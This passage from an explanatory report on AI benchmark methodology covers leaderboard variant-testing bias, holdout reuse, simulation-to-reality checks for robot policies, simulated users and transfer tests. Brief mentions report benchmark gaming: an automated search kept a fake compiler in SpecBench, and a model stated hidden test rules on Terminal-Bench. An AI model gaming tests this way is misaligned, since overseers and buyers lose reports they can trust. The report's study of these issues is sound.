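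Singh and colleagues also tried this on the live site by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The operators replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. They are right, since identical models would differ by at least 17 points in about a quarter of such tests. But a company with many private tests can exploit this noise. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably includes some real difference.

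Under rules the operators introduced in May 2025, LMArena (2025) would mark a score "provisional" if more than ten models had gone through private testing in parallel. The label would stay until the model had 2,000 fresh votes from after its release. A company could still gain about 10 points, without any label, by choosing the best of ten identical models. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) had extended the label, now "preliminary", to every released model that had been through anonymous testing. The rule remains in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, which still allows companies to test several variants and see the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked the operators to publish every score permanently and to cap the number of variants, for example at three at a time. Neither policy requires this, so readers still can't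 count a company's attempts.

New votes remove the bias completely only if the operators discard the votes that decided the winner. If they pool 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the bias remains. The policies do not specify whether the operators discard the old votes or pool them.

### Reusing a holdout set after seeing the scores

The calculations so far assume that developers built all their versions before seeing any scores. In that case, one holdout set can check an enormous number of systems. If $k$ systems are fixed in advance and each is scored on the same $n$ items, the chance that any of the scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

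$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

On a test of 4,000 items, a single system's score is guaranteed with 95% confidence to be within 2.1 points of its true value. If 1,000 systems take the test, all their scores are within 3.6 points with the same confidence, and for a million systems the margin is 4.7 points.

The guarantee no longer holds once developers use earlier scores to design later systems. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack that requires no ability to answer the questions. Suppose a contest has 4,000 yes-or-no questions with hidden answers. The attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses and keeps the lists that score above 50%. For each question, the attacker then submits the answer that most of the kept lists gave. Each kept list matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these advantages into a higher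 score.

The combined list would score about 61%, compared with about 52.6% for the best of the 1,000 random lists, but it would score 50% on new questions. The inflation from this attack grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, much faster than the bias from choosing the highest score.

Honest researchers can do something similar by keeping each change that raised the holdout score and combining them. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 holdout cases, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so there was nothing to learn. Their simulated analyst looked for measurements correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored more than 63% on both sets, although its true accuracy was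 50%. The analyst had used both sets to build the classifier, so the agreement between the training and holdout scores was not as reassuring as it would normally be.

### Revealing less after each test

An examiner who wants to reuse a holdout set can limit what developers learn from it. The simplest way is to answer only yes or no, as *The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes. For example, if a developer claims that a new version passes at least 80% of items, the examiner says only whether the holdout set confirms the claim.

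This works because a developer who has heard only "no" could have planned the same sequence of versions in advance by assuming that every answer would be "no". The guarantee for systems fixed in advance therefore still applies up to the first "yes", and the number of false claims the set can reject grows exponentially with the set's size. After a few confirmed claims, the examiner needs a new set. Nakkiran and Błasiok suggest keeping a second holdout set to measure how strong a confirmed result is.

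A contest leaderboard has to publish scores, so yes or no is not enough. Blum and Hardt designed the *Ladder* for this purpose:

1. Set a step size, such as 1 point.
2. Score each new submission on the holdout set.
3. If it beats the best published score by more than the step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

With a step of 1 point, the published score can rise only about 100 times, no matter how many submissions arrive. Between rises, contestants learn only that they have not made a clear improvement. This limits the number of possible histories of the contest. Blum and Hardt apply the guarantee for fixed systems to every submission in all of them, and prove that the error in the best published score is at most on the order of $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$.

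With 1,000 submissions to a test set of ordinary size (4,000 items), the proof guarantees only that the best score is within about 22 points of the truth, even with the most favourable step size. The Ladder did far better in simulation. Blum and Hardt ran a version of the random-guess attack, adapted to work better against the Ladder, on 4,000 hidden answers. An ordinary leaderboard gave a badly inflated score, while the Ladder's error was no larger than you would expect from picking the best of the random lists.

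They also give a tuning-free version that sets the step to the standard error of the item-by-item difference between the new submission and the current best. For example, if the two disagree on 10% of 4,000 items, the new submission has to lead by more than half a percentage point.

Blum and Hardt then used the Ladder to replay 1,785 real submissions from 200 teams in a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The top ten finished in nearly the same order as in the original contest. Because the original contest had shown little overfitting, the replay is evidence that the Ladder does not disrupt an honest contest, but it did not test whether the Ladder works when teams exploit the leaderboard.

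Contestants can weaken the Ladder by opening extra accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one contestant holds. Blum and Hardt's more cautious version avoids this by limiting feedback per leaderboard place instead of per team.

*Thresholdout*, the method that Dwork and colleagues propose, is for developers who want an answer about every version, including the ones that are no improvement. It compares the score on the training data with the score on the holdout set:

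1. The examiner sets a threshold, such as 4 points, and a budget, such as ten failures.
2. For each version, the examiner calculates both scores.
3. If the gap between them is below the threshold, the examiner returns the training score. The developer learns only that this score was about right.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, the examiner returns the holdout score with some random noise added and deducts one from the budget.
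5. When the budget runs out, the examiner stops answering.

The examiner also adds noise to the threshold so developers can't work out how the system did on individual items by making small changes and seeing how the reply changes. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout reported an accuracy within about 4 percentage points of the true 50%. When Dwork and colleagues gave 20 of the measurements a real link to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

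In theory, the number of questions Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number of failures grows more slowly than the square of that size. The constants in the proof make this impractical. An examiner would need nearly 70 million items to guarantee answers within 5 points for 1,000 versions and ten failures. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their experiments and say the theoretical values are not meant for direct use.

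The method does not need training data, because the proof works with any initial estimate of the score. An examiner of language models could use the score on a public set as that estimate. But if contamination had inflated the public scores by more than the threshold, nearly every version would fail the comparison, and the budget would soon run out.

### Why reuse has done less harm than feared

Kaggle has mostly relied on cruder protections, such as limiting how often contestants can submit and rounding the scores. Even so, Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found little evidence of substantial overfitting in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. They compared each competition's public ranking, which contestants could see throughout, with its final ranking, which was based on items used only once.

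The rebuilt ImageNet test of the same year supports the same conclusion. Scores on it fell by 11 to 14 points, but rankings held. Choosing the luckiest model can explain almost none of that fall. The original test set has 50,000 images, so at 75% accuracy the standard error is about 0.2 points, and the best of 10,000 equally good models would gain less than 1 point by luck.

The custom of publishing only clear improvements, which Blum and Hardt compare to the Ladder, may be one reason reusing test sets has done so little harm. Correlated errors probably help too. When Blum and Hardt rescored the photo contest's 50 best submissions on random halves of the data, the scores tended to rise and fall together, apparently because the submissions failed on much the same photos. Kaggle contestants, unlike a company that advertises its public score, also have a reason not to chase that score, because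 they know a separate set will decide the prize.

Both studies are from 2019, and the conditions that protected those tests hold less well for today's models. Many current tests are much smaller than ImageNet. DeepSWE has 113 coding tasks, so a 70% pass rate on a test of that size has a standard error of 4.3 points. Among 20 versions that are all equally good, the best would score about 8 points above 70% by chance if their errors were independent, or about 4 points above if their errors had a correlation of 0.75.

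Developers can also automate the search for a higher score. A person writing each version by hand might notice that an improvement made no sense, but an automated search may keep it, as happened with the fake compiler in SpecBench.

Arena shares conversations from its tests, as well as scores, with the companies whose models took part. Singh and colleagues trained versions of a model on different amounts of this data. When its share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve. Arena's operators point out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts judged by a language model, so the result doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself. It does suggest that data from a test can improve performance on similar questions without making a model better in general.

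The Kaggle and ImageNet results are therefore good reasons to trust a clear lead on a large test, even one that researchers have used many times. But they only weakly support trusting a 2-point lead on a 100-task test after an unknown number of attempts.

### Investment backtests

Investors face the same problem when they choose a trading rule by backtest, a simulation of how the rule would have performed on past prices. Suppose an analyst tries 100 worthless rules. Each has a true average return the same as cash, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Over five years of prices, the standard error of the average yearly return is about 4.5 points. If the rules' results are independent, the best of the 100 will appear to have earned about 11% a year more than cash.

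Holding back the most recent years of prices helps only partly, because the analyst lived through those years and may have chosen rules that suit them, such as avoiding bank shares before a well-known crash. Prices from after the analyst has fixed the rule give a cleaner test, but collecting enough of them takes time. With the same yearly variation, an 11% advantage would take about three more years of trading to reach two standard errors.

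## Checking performance claimed from simulation

A backtest replays real market prices, but most simulators for robots and other AI systems have to create an artificial world, so a performance claim based on such a simulator needs two checks. For example, a robot may score 94% on simulated deliveries because its developers trained it on the same scenarios. Testing it on new scenarios in the same simulator can reveal this. The robot may also score well because simulated streets are easier than real ones, which only a test on real deliveries can reveal.

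Passing one check is little evidence of passing the other. A robot that copes with any simulated street may still slip on a real wet kerb. If the robot has memorised the test routes, its score will be inflated even in a perfectly realistic simulator.

### What to hold out

A simulator builds each run from a scene, a task and a robot, then fills in the random details from a number called a seed. An examiner can hold out any of these:

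| What is new in the test | Example | Habit it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The cup starts a centimetre further left | Replaying one exact run |
| Layout or level | The cup and the plate swap places | Reaching for a remembered position |
| Object | A mug of a shape never used in training | Recognising only particular objects |
| Instruction | "Move the plate" in a scene where training always asked for the cup | Ignoring the words |
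| Robot or camera | The camera is higher | Relying on one viewpoint |

Testing on new seeds alone is a weak check because seeds vary only what the simulator's designers chose to randomise. If a cup's starting position never varies by more than a centimetre, a thousand new seeds will give nearly identical tests. Published seeds are an even weaker check because a simulator can repeat a run exactly, so developers can tune a system to the runs that will be scored. The robotics company X Square Robot warns of this in *X2Real* (2026), a report on its own benchmark.

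X Square Robot recorded its training demonstrations in a simulated green-screen booth, then tested robots with different backgrounds, objects, layouts and instructions. The best of four policies (programs that control a robot) succeeded in 53.9% of runs under familiar conditions and 34.3% under new ones. Some of the new conditions may also have been inherently harder, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

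### Game levels: CoinRun and Procgen

Researchers who trained programs to play video games used to test them on the same levels used for training. In 2018 Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well such programs played levels they had not seen. Their game, CoinRun, generates a new level from each seed, and the program has to run and jump past obstacles to reach a coin. They trained programs on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Programs trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on familiar ones, and a gap remained even at 16,000.

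The same group then built Procgen, a set of 16 such games, and published the results in 2020. In many of the games, an AI player needed as many as 10,000 training levels before it did about as well on new levels as on the ones it had trained on. The group proposed a standard test in which developers train on 500 levels and report the score on levels from the full range.

New levels from the same generator can all allow the same shortcut. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the far end of the level. In 2022 Langosco and colleagues put it elsewhere, and agents that had done well on new levels often ran past it to the end. They had learned to run to the end of the level rather than to get the coin, and testing them on more levels from the original generator would not have revealed this.

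### LIBERO-PRO: moved objects and new tasks

LIBERO is the most widely used simulated benchmark for vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. It has 40 household tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that each test task has the same instruction, surroundings, objects and rule for success as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

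Researchers made new versions of standard simulated tasks by changing the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. π0 and π0.5 passed more than 90% of the standard tests. OpenVLA and π0 failed every attempt when the objects' positions or the task changed.

π0.5 was a partial exception. Zhou and colleagues single out its success rate of 0.38 on the Goal tasks with moved objects. The full results, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, list by group, show that this was its best score but not its only success:

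| π0.5 | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved | 20% | 17% | 38% | 8% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 1% | 1% | 0% | 1% |

The abstract of *LIBERO-PRO* therefore overstates the result for π0.5 with moved objects when it describes a collapse to 0.0%. But bad luck can't explain the zeros. Each zero covers 500 episodes across a group's ten tasks, and a model with a true success rate of even 1% would almost certainly have succeeded at least once.

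Zhou and colleagues also describe individual runs, but don't count how often each behaviour occurred. After training on "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", a model reached for a can of soup that stood in the bottle's place. When the bottle was removed and nothing replaced it, the model closed its gripper on empty air. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was "xxx" or a string of random letters, which shows that the instruction had almost no effect on its movements in that scene.

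Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised movements. One reason, according to Xu and colleagues, is that a robot demonstration contains many different images but only one instruction, so a model can often learn what to do from the images alone. The failures may therefore come from how developers trained these versions, and don't show that this kind of model can't follow instructions.

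The models did better when Zhou and colleagues only reworded the instruction or recoloured an object. That is weak evidence of understanding, because a robot that replays the old movement will also pass these tests. A holdout set should include scenarios in which the old movement fails.

### LIBERO-Plus and the scores of 2026

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) presents a larger set of altered LIBERO tasks, with 10,030 variants. *DIVA* (2026) lists how many there are of each kind, and about 70% change only the camera, the lighting, the background, the image quality or the wording. The movement that solves the original task would still work in these variants, so the benchmark is a good test of whether a robot's vision copes with change but a weaker test of whether the robot follows instructions.

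Even so, it separates models that LIBERO can't. The scores below are for models that had no training on the variants.

| Model | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| ABot-M0 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| Libra-VLA | 97.2% | 79.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.3% | 59.1% |

The figures come from *RoboSeed* (2026), *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) and *PAIR* (Feng, Sun and Li, 2026). The four models score within 0.6 points of each other on LIBERO, about what chance would produce in 2,000 episodes, but they are 21 points apart on LIBERO-Plus. A buyer who chose the model with the highest LIBERO score would have picked the one with the lowest LIBERO-Plus score.

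The overall score hides large differences in how well a model handles each kind of change. Libra-VLA succeeded in 97.9% of episodes with new lighting but only 48.8% of those with a new starting pose for the arm. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports almost the opposite pattern for another model, with 96.2% for new starting poses, 58.4% for rearranged objects and 87.8% overall. The better model for a warehouse depends on what changes there from day to day.

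Developers can also train on LIBERO-Plus's own training set. When Wei and colleagues did this, Libra-VLA's score with a moved camera rose from 68.9% to 94.5%, while its score for new starting poses fell from 48.8% to 41.8%. After such training, the benchmark no longer tests how a model handles unfamiliar kinds of change, so an examiner who wants to test that has to invent new kinds.

Scores from different papers may not be comparable. Wei and colleagues measured 75.7% for π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus after training it on the variants, but *ΔWAM* implies a score of 85.7% for the same model.

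### A reasoning model trained only in simulation

In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (November 2026), Tang, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model that reasons in writing before it responds, on simulated tasks, rewarding it for each success. It had no recorded demonstrations to copy. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 1.6% to 74.4%, still far below π0.5's 96.9%.

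The order reversed on the *LIBERO-PRO* variants:

| | Qwen after training | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LIBERO | 74.4% | 96.9% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 57.4% | 0.75% |
| Objects swapped | 57.5% | 20.8% |
| All four kinds of change tested | 62.1% | 53.3% |

π0.5 kept its lead when only the wording or the look of the objects changed. It also lost no more than Qwen did on LIBERO-Plus, about 11 points against 12. So the benefit of the new training appears mainly where the robot has to do something different. Tang and colleagues took the π0.5 scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the model, but a difference of 57 points on new tasks is too large for small differences in procedure to explain.

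They also held out the whole group of Long tasks during the first stage of training, when Qwen practised on the Spatial, Object and Goal tasks. Qwen's success rate on the Long tasks still rose from 0.4% to 39.0%, and it reached 53.2% once training included them. Only the 39.0% supports a claim about longer tasks that the model has not practised.

Finally, they ran the model on a real two-armed robot that it had never controlled. After further simulated practice at picking up objects and aligning blocks, it succeeded in 18 of 30 real trials of those two tasks, while the original Qwen model succeeded in none. In simulation, the trained model succeeded about 74% of the time on the same mix of tasks. With 30 real trials, the 95% interval is about 42% to 75%, so the true rate on the real robot could be close to the simulated one or more than 30 points lower.

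### Measuring agreement with reality

An examiner needs results from more than one system to tell whether a simulator is good at comparing systems. The examiner runs several systems both in the simulator and in reality, then checks whether the simulator ranks them in the right order and whether it predicts their real success rates.

Spearman's rank correlation measures the order. If $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s rank in simulation and its rank in reality, and $K$ systems have no tied scores,

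$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{K(K^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The mean absolute error measures the prediction of success rates. With $s_i$ for the real rate and $\hat{s}_i$ for the simulated one,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i |\hat{s}_i - s_i|.$$

Take five delivery robots and two simulators:

| | A | B | C | D | E | $\rho$ | MAE |
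|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 70% | 68% | 60% | 52% | 45% | | |
| Simulator X | 94% | 92% | 86% | 80% | 75% | 1.0 | 26.4 points |
| Simulator Y | 68% | 70% | 58% | 54% | 43% | 0.9 | 2 points |

Simulator X is the better guide to which robot to buy, but the 94% it predicts is much higher than the real rate. Simulator Y predicts the rates well but ranks two almost equally good robots in the wrong order.

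Since a swap like that does little harm, many robotics papers also report the mean maximum rank violation. For each system, researchers find the largest real difference in success rate among its pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order, then average these differences over the systems. For simulator Y, the result is only 0.8 points. Papers often give the ordinary (Pearson) correlation too, but a high value, such as simulator X's, which is above 0.99, doesn't mean that the predicted rates are right.

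### How well robot simulators agree with real robots

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports both measures for HF-WM, a simulator that generates video of what a robot's movements would cause. The researchers took six policies from RoboArena, a project that compares policies on real robots, and used the same 90 real sessions for each, or 540 in total. HF-WM received the first camera image and the robot's recorded movements and generated the rest of the session. GPT-5 judged from the video whether the task had succeeded. The rank correlation with the real results was 0.956 and the mean error was 2.41 points. The predicted order was wrong only in showing a tie between two policies whose real results differed by one success.

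An error of 2.41 points is smaller than the typical difference between two separate sets of 90 real runs of the same policy, which is 5 or 6 points at middling success rates. HF-WM could be this accurate because it started from the same scenes as the real robot and received the movements the robot had made. Its reliance on those movements is also the main limit of the result. The policies never had to react to the generated images, and each one had to run on a real robot first. The study shows that HF-WM predicts the consequences of known movements well, but not that it can replace the robot when testing a new policy.

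In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran that harder test by letting eight policies respond to each generated image, so that an error in the video could affect the next movement. Over 4,186 runs, the rank correlation with RoboArena was 0.970. They scored progress from 0 to 5 instead of counting successes, so the result supports a claim about the order of the policies but not their success rates.

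Other simulators are good for telling which policy is better but less reliable for estimating success rates. In *YUBI-Real2Sim*, Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues (2026) rebuilt three real scenes in a simulator and compared two policies on three tasks in each. The policy that did better in simulation also did better in reality in 8 of 9 comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well only about 2% of the time. But they don't claim that the simulated success rates match the real ones. The simulated rates could be too high because an object sticks to the simulated gripper once both fingers touch it, so it never slips out.

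Simulated success rates can also be too low. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success, although the simulation ranked three policies correctly on both tasks. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports the same pattern for eight versions of a Google policy.

Simulators are often unreliable even for ranking policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three established simulators with real results for five policies. The average rank correlations were 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM. On real robots, unfamiliar objects reduced performance the most, followed by changed layouts. REALM reproduced this order, but in VLA-Arena changed layouts had the larger effect, which could lead developers to work on the wrong weakness.

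REALM's rank correlation with real results rose from 0.70 to 0.875 after the policies received a little extra training inside it. But the researchers had chosen REALM because it agreed best with their real results for five policies, and they measured the improvement on the same five, so an examiner should confirm the gain on other policies.

Five policies are too few to show much about whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. If it ranked five policies at random, a single rank correlation with their real-world ranking would reach 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. Running more simulated episodes of the same policies doesn't fix this. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) describes 3,876 simulated episodes, but they cover only five versions of robot policies, and the simulator put about two of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

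### Correcting a simulator with paired real runs

If a company can afford some real runs, it can use them to correct the simulated score. Nishizawa and colleagues mention SureSim, a method that does this with pairs of real and simulated trials. In the simplest version of the idea, the examiner runs a few scenarios both ways and adds the average difference to the score from a much larger simulated test:

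$$\hat{p} = \bar{s}_{\text{all}} + (\bar{r}_{\text{pairs}} - \bar{s}_{\text{pairs}}).$$

Suppose the robot completes 94% of 2,000 simulated deliveries. On 100 other routes, which the examiner tests both in simulation and in reality, it completes 93 simulated deliveries and 75 real ones. Subtracting this 18-point gap from 94% gives a corrected estimate of 76%.

How much precision the simulator adds depends on how often it fails on the same routes as the real robot. If 20 of the 100 paired routes succeed only in simulation and 2 succeed only in reality, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 4.4 points. The 100 real deliveries alone would give 4.3, so the 2,000 simulated ones add no precision. With a stricter simulator, the robot might complete 79% of the 2,000 deliveries and 78 of the 100 paired ones, with simulation and reality disagreeing on only 7 routes. The estimate would again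 be 76%, but the standard error would fall to 2.8 points, about what 240 real deliveries would give.

The correction applies only to the system and the kind of route in the pairs. If developers train the robot in the simulator for another month, it may improve much more there than on the street, so the examiner needs new pairs.

### Simulated users

Tests of chatbots and customer service agents often use simulated people. In τ-bench, for example, a language model plays the airline customer. Simulated customers cost little and don't get tired, but the score is useful only if real customers would produce similar results.

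Bean and colleagues tested whether chatbots' medical knowledge helps the people who use them in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the full descriptions directly. People who used the same chatbots did so in at most about a third of cases, which was no better than the control group.

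The researchers then had a language model play the patient. The simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 61% of the time. That figure was closer to the human result than the direct test's was, but it would still have overstated the chatbots' usefulness by more than 25 points. Real people often left out important symptoms or missed a correct suggestion.

The chatbots in this study are now old. Newer ones may be better at drawing out missing details, and simulated users may also have become more realistic. Either change would alter the size of the error, so a company that relies on simulated customers should compare them with a sample of real customers using its current system.

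### What official standards ask for

Regulators and engineering bodies have accepted some simulation evidence for years. In their standards, they generally ask the developer to state what decision the simulation will support, show that the software calculates correctly, compare its results with real measurements, and report the remaining uncertainty. They ask for more evidence when a mistake would do more harm.

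The US Food and Drug Administration published guidance in 2023 on assessing simulations used as evidence for medical devices. The manufacturer first states the question and the simulation's exact role in answering it. It then assesses the risk of relying on the simulation, based on how much the decision depends on the simulation and how serious a wrong decision would be. That risk determines how closely the simulation must match laboratory or clinical measurements, and under what conditions.

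A published example for the engineering standard behind this approach uses a simulation of how much a blood pump damages red blood cells. The simulation needs stronger supporting evidence if the pump will assist a patient's heart for a long time than if it will run for a few hours during surgery, even though the pump and the software are the same.

The guidance covers simulations based on physics or known biological mechanisms and excludes standalone machine-learning models, so it would not apply to a video generator such as HF-WM. Its reasoning still applies to the delivery robot. The company could use a rough simulator to choose three of its forty controllers for street trials, because the trials would probably reveal a bad choice. It would need far better evidence to replace the trials with the simulator.

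## Transfer tests: repeating the test under new conditions

A transfer test, such as a street trial of the delivery robot, measures the same ability under conditions that differ from the original ones in a stated way. Holdout items from the same source as the training data can't replace a transfer test, because they share that source's peculiarities.

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from two American institutions. Its AUROC was 0.931 on other patients from those institutions, but 0.815 on patients from hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the X-rays from one institution showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so ranking X-rays by institution alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network could have learned much the same rule, since a similar network could identify an X-ray's institution almost every time. The researchers had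 correctly kept training and test patients separate. The 0.931 was a sound estimate for that mixture of patients, but a poor guide for a doctor, who has to tell apart patients in a single hospital.

### Four kinds of transfer test

Transfer tests differ in how far they move from the original conditions. From nearest to furthest, they are:

| Transfer test | What changes | Claim that a good score supports |
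|---|---|---|
| Altered items | Details of known items, such as one requirement | The system solves these tasks instead of repeating familiar answers |
| Another source | The authors or projects that supply the items | The ability isn't tied to one author's style or one set of projects |
| Another site or population | The hospital, company or group of users | The system will work in places like the new one |
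| Actual work | The task, its surroundings and the standard for success | The system can do this job |

When an examiner changes only one detail of a test, a drop in the score has few possible causes. A test on actual work better predicts the performance a buyer will get, but it changes so much at once that the cause of a drop is hard to find. Someone who suspects overfitting should therefore start with items that have one detail changed, while a buyer should go straight to the test closest to their actual work that they can run.

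### Fixing the change in advance

Before running the system, the examiner should write down what will change, what will stay the same, who will grade the results, and how large a drop would count against the claim. Otherwise the examiner could try ten alterations and report only the one with the largest drop, which is as misleading as reporting only the best of many scores. Even if none of the ten affects performance, the largest measured drop will average about 6 points when each has an independent standard error of 4 points.

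The examiner also has to choose which tasks to alter without looking at the system's results. Suppose a system always solves 50 of 100 tasks and has a 50% chance of solving each of the others. It passes about 75 on the first run. If the examiner alters only those 75, the system's pass rate on them will fall from 100% to about 83% on the next run even if the alterations make no difference, because some of the first passes were lucky.

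The original score must also be high enough for a drop to be measurable. *RealSWE* (2026) rewrites known coding tasks as the kind of request a user would make. It considered using DeepSWE's tasks, but only 19 of the 113 were suitable, and the best of its four models solved none of those 19 even with the original wording. Rewording the tasks could not have lowered that score, so *RealSWE* used tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro instead.

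### Altered coding tasks: MaxxBench

Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released MaxxBench in October 2026 to test whether coding agents can adapt to changes in familiar tasks. It changes either the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring lowercase filenames. An agent that reproduces a remembered solution should fail the new tests, but one that reads the instructions and can do the work could still pass. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the changes sharply reduced many agents' scores.

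The GAIR researchers reran the comparison with two models on the same 89 tasks, running each original task four times and each altered task twice. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The standard error of each drop would be 6 or 7 points even if repeating the runs and pairing the tasks added no precision. Kimi's drop of 15.8 points is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, and DeepSeek's drop of 13.3 points probably isn't either.

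They suggest that the models may have overfitted to the benchmark. Another possible explanation is that the altered tasks are harder, which the comparison doesn't control for. An extra requirement gives an agent one more thing to get wrong. If Kimi failed to meet the new requirement in 10% of the attempts that would otherwise have passed, its score would fall to about 75%, which would account for more than half of the drop.

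Kimi K3.1 Pro also lost only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek, although it might seem more likely to have overfitted because it stated hidden test rules on Terminal-Bench. Either both models had overfitted to DeepSWE by about the same amount, or most of the drop came from the changes themselves. Adding the same kinds of requirement to newly written tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If scores on those tasks also fell by 14 points, familiarity with DeepSWE could not explain that drop.

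### Altered medical questions

Bedi and colleagues made a similar change to medical exam questions in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct choice. After clinicians checked that the new questions still made sense, 68 remained. All six language models scored lower on them, by 9 to 38 percentage points.

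A model that picks whichever option looks most familiar would fail these questions, so the large drops are a good reason to doubt that the weaker models reason their way to their answers. But the change also makes a question harder for people, who have to rule out every other option instead of recognising the right one. Without doctors' scores on both versions, we can't tell how much of the 38 points comes from this added difficulty. The smallest drop is six questions, which could be partly luck. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are also outdated.

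### New companies and new hospitals

Testing on items from another source can show whether a score depends on where the original items came from. Most coding benchmarks use open-source projects, so Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses private code that the company licensed from businesses, with tasks such as calculating taxes and moving customers' records. (It is unrelated to *RealSWE*.) The best system, Claude Fable 5.1, scored 38.8%. Although Specific Labs graded 640 attempts in total, the benchmark has only ten tasks, so the standard error of that score is roughly 10 to 15 points. The result suggests that private business code is difficult for current agents, but it is too imprecise to compare closely with a score on public code.

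In medicine, testing a system on patients from a new place is called external validation. The best-known case involved a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, developed the program using data from about 405,000 patient visits in three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

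In 2021, Wong and colleagues published a test of the program on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, it raised an alert for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. A hospital with similar patients would therefore have had many false alarms and would still have needed another way to catch most cases.

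The gap between Epic's figures and 0.63 reflects more than the change of hospital. Wong and colleagues used a different definition of sepsis, and Epic objected to their methods. The program's inputs also included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics, which often means the doctor already suspects an infection. A 2024 study from the same university found that the program did much worse when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. Moving the program to another hospital would not cause that weakness, and a test on a held-out sample from the original hospitals, scored in the old way, would probably have missed it.

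A test at one new site also can't show how much accuracy varies between sites. When other researchers tested the program at nine hospitals in a single network in 2023, its accuracy varied widely, and it tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer. Thousands of extra patients from Michigan would have made the Michigan figure more precise but would not have revealed this variation. A supplier that claims its product works in hospitals in general needs results from many hospitals, reported separately. A hospital that wants to buy the product mainly needs a test on its own patients. Epic overhauled the program in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before using it.

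### Epoch AI's own work

The furthest transfer test is to give a system real work and judge the result as an employer would. Epoch AI did this in October 2026 with 11 tasks from its staff's work, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Each of the six models had its own workspace and about as much background information as a new employee, and made one attempt without help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the criteria for human work.

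A second round in November included those models' successors. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six models in this round met the standard for employees on any task.

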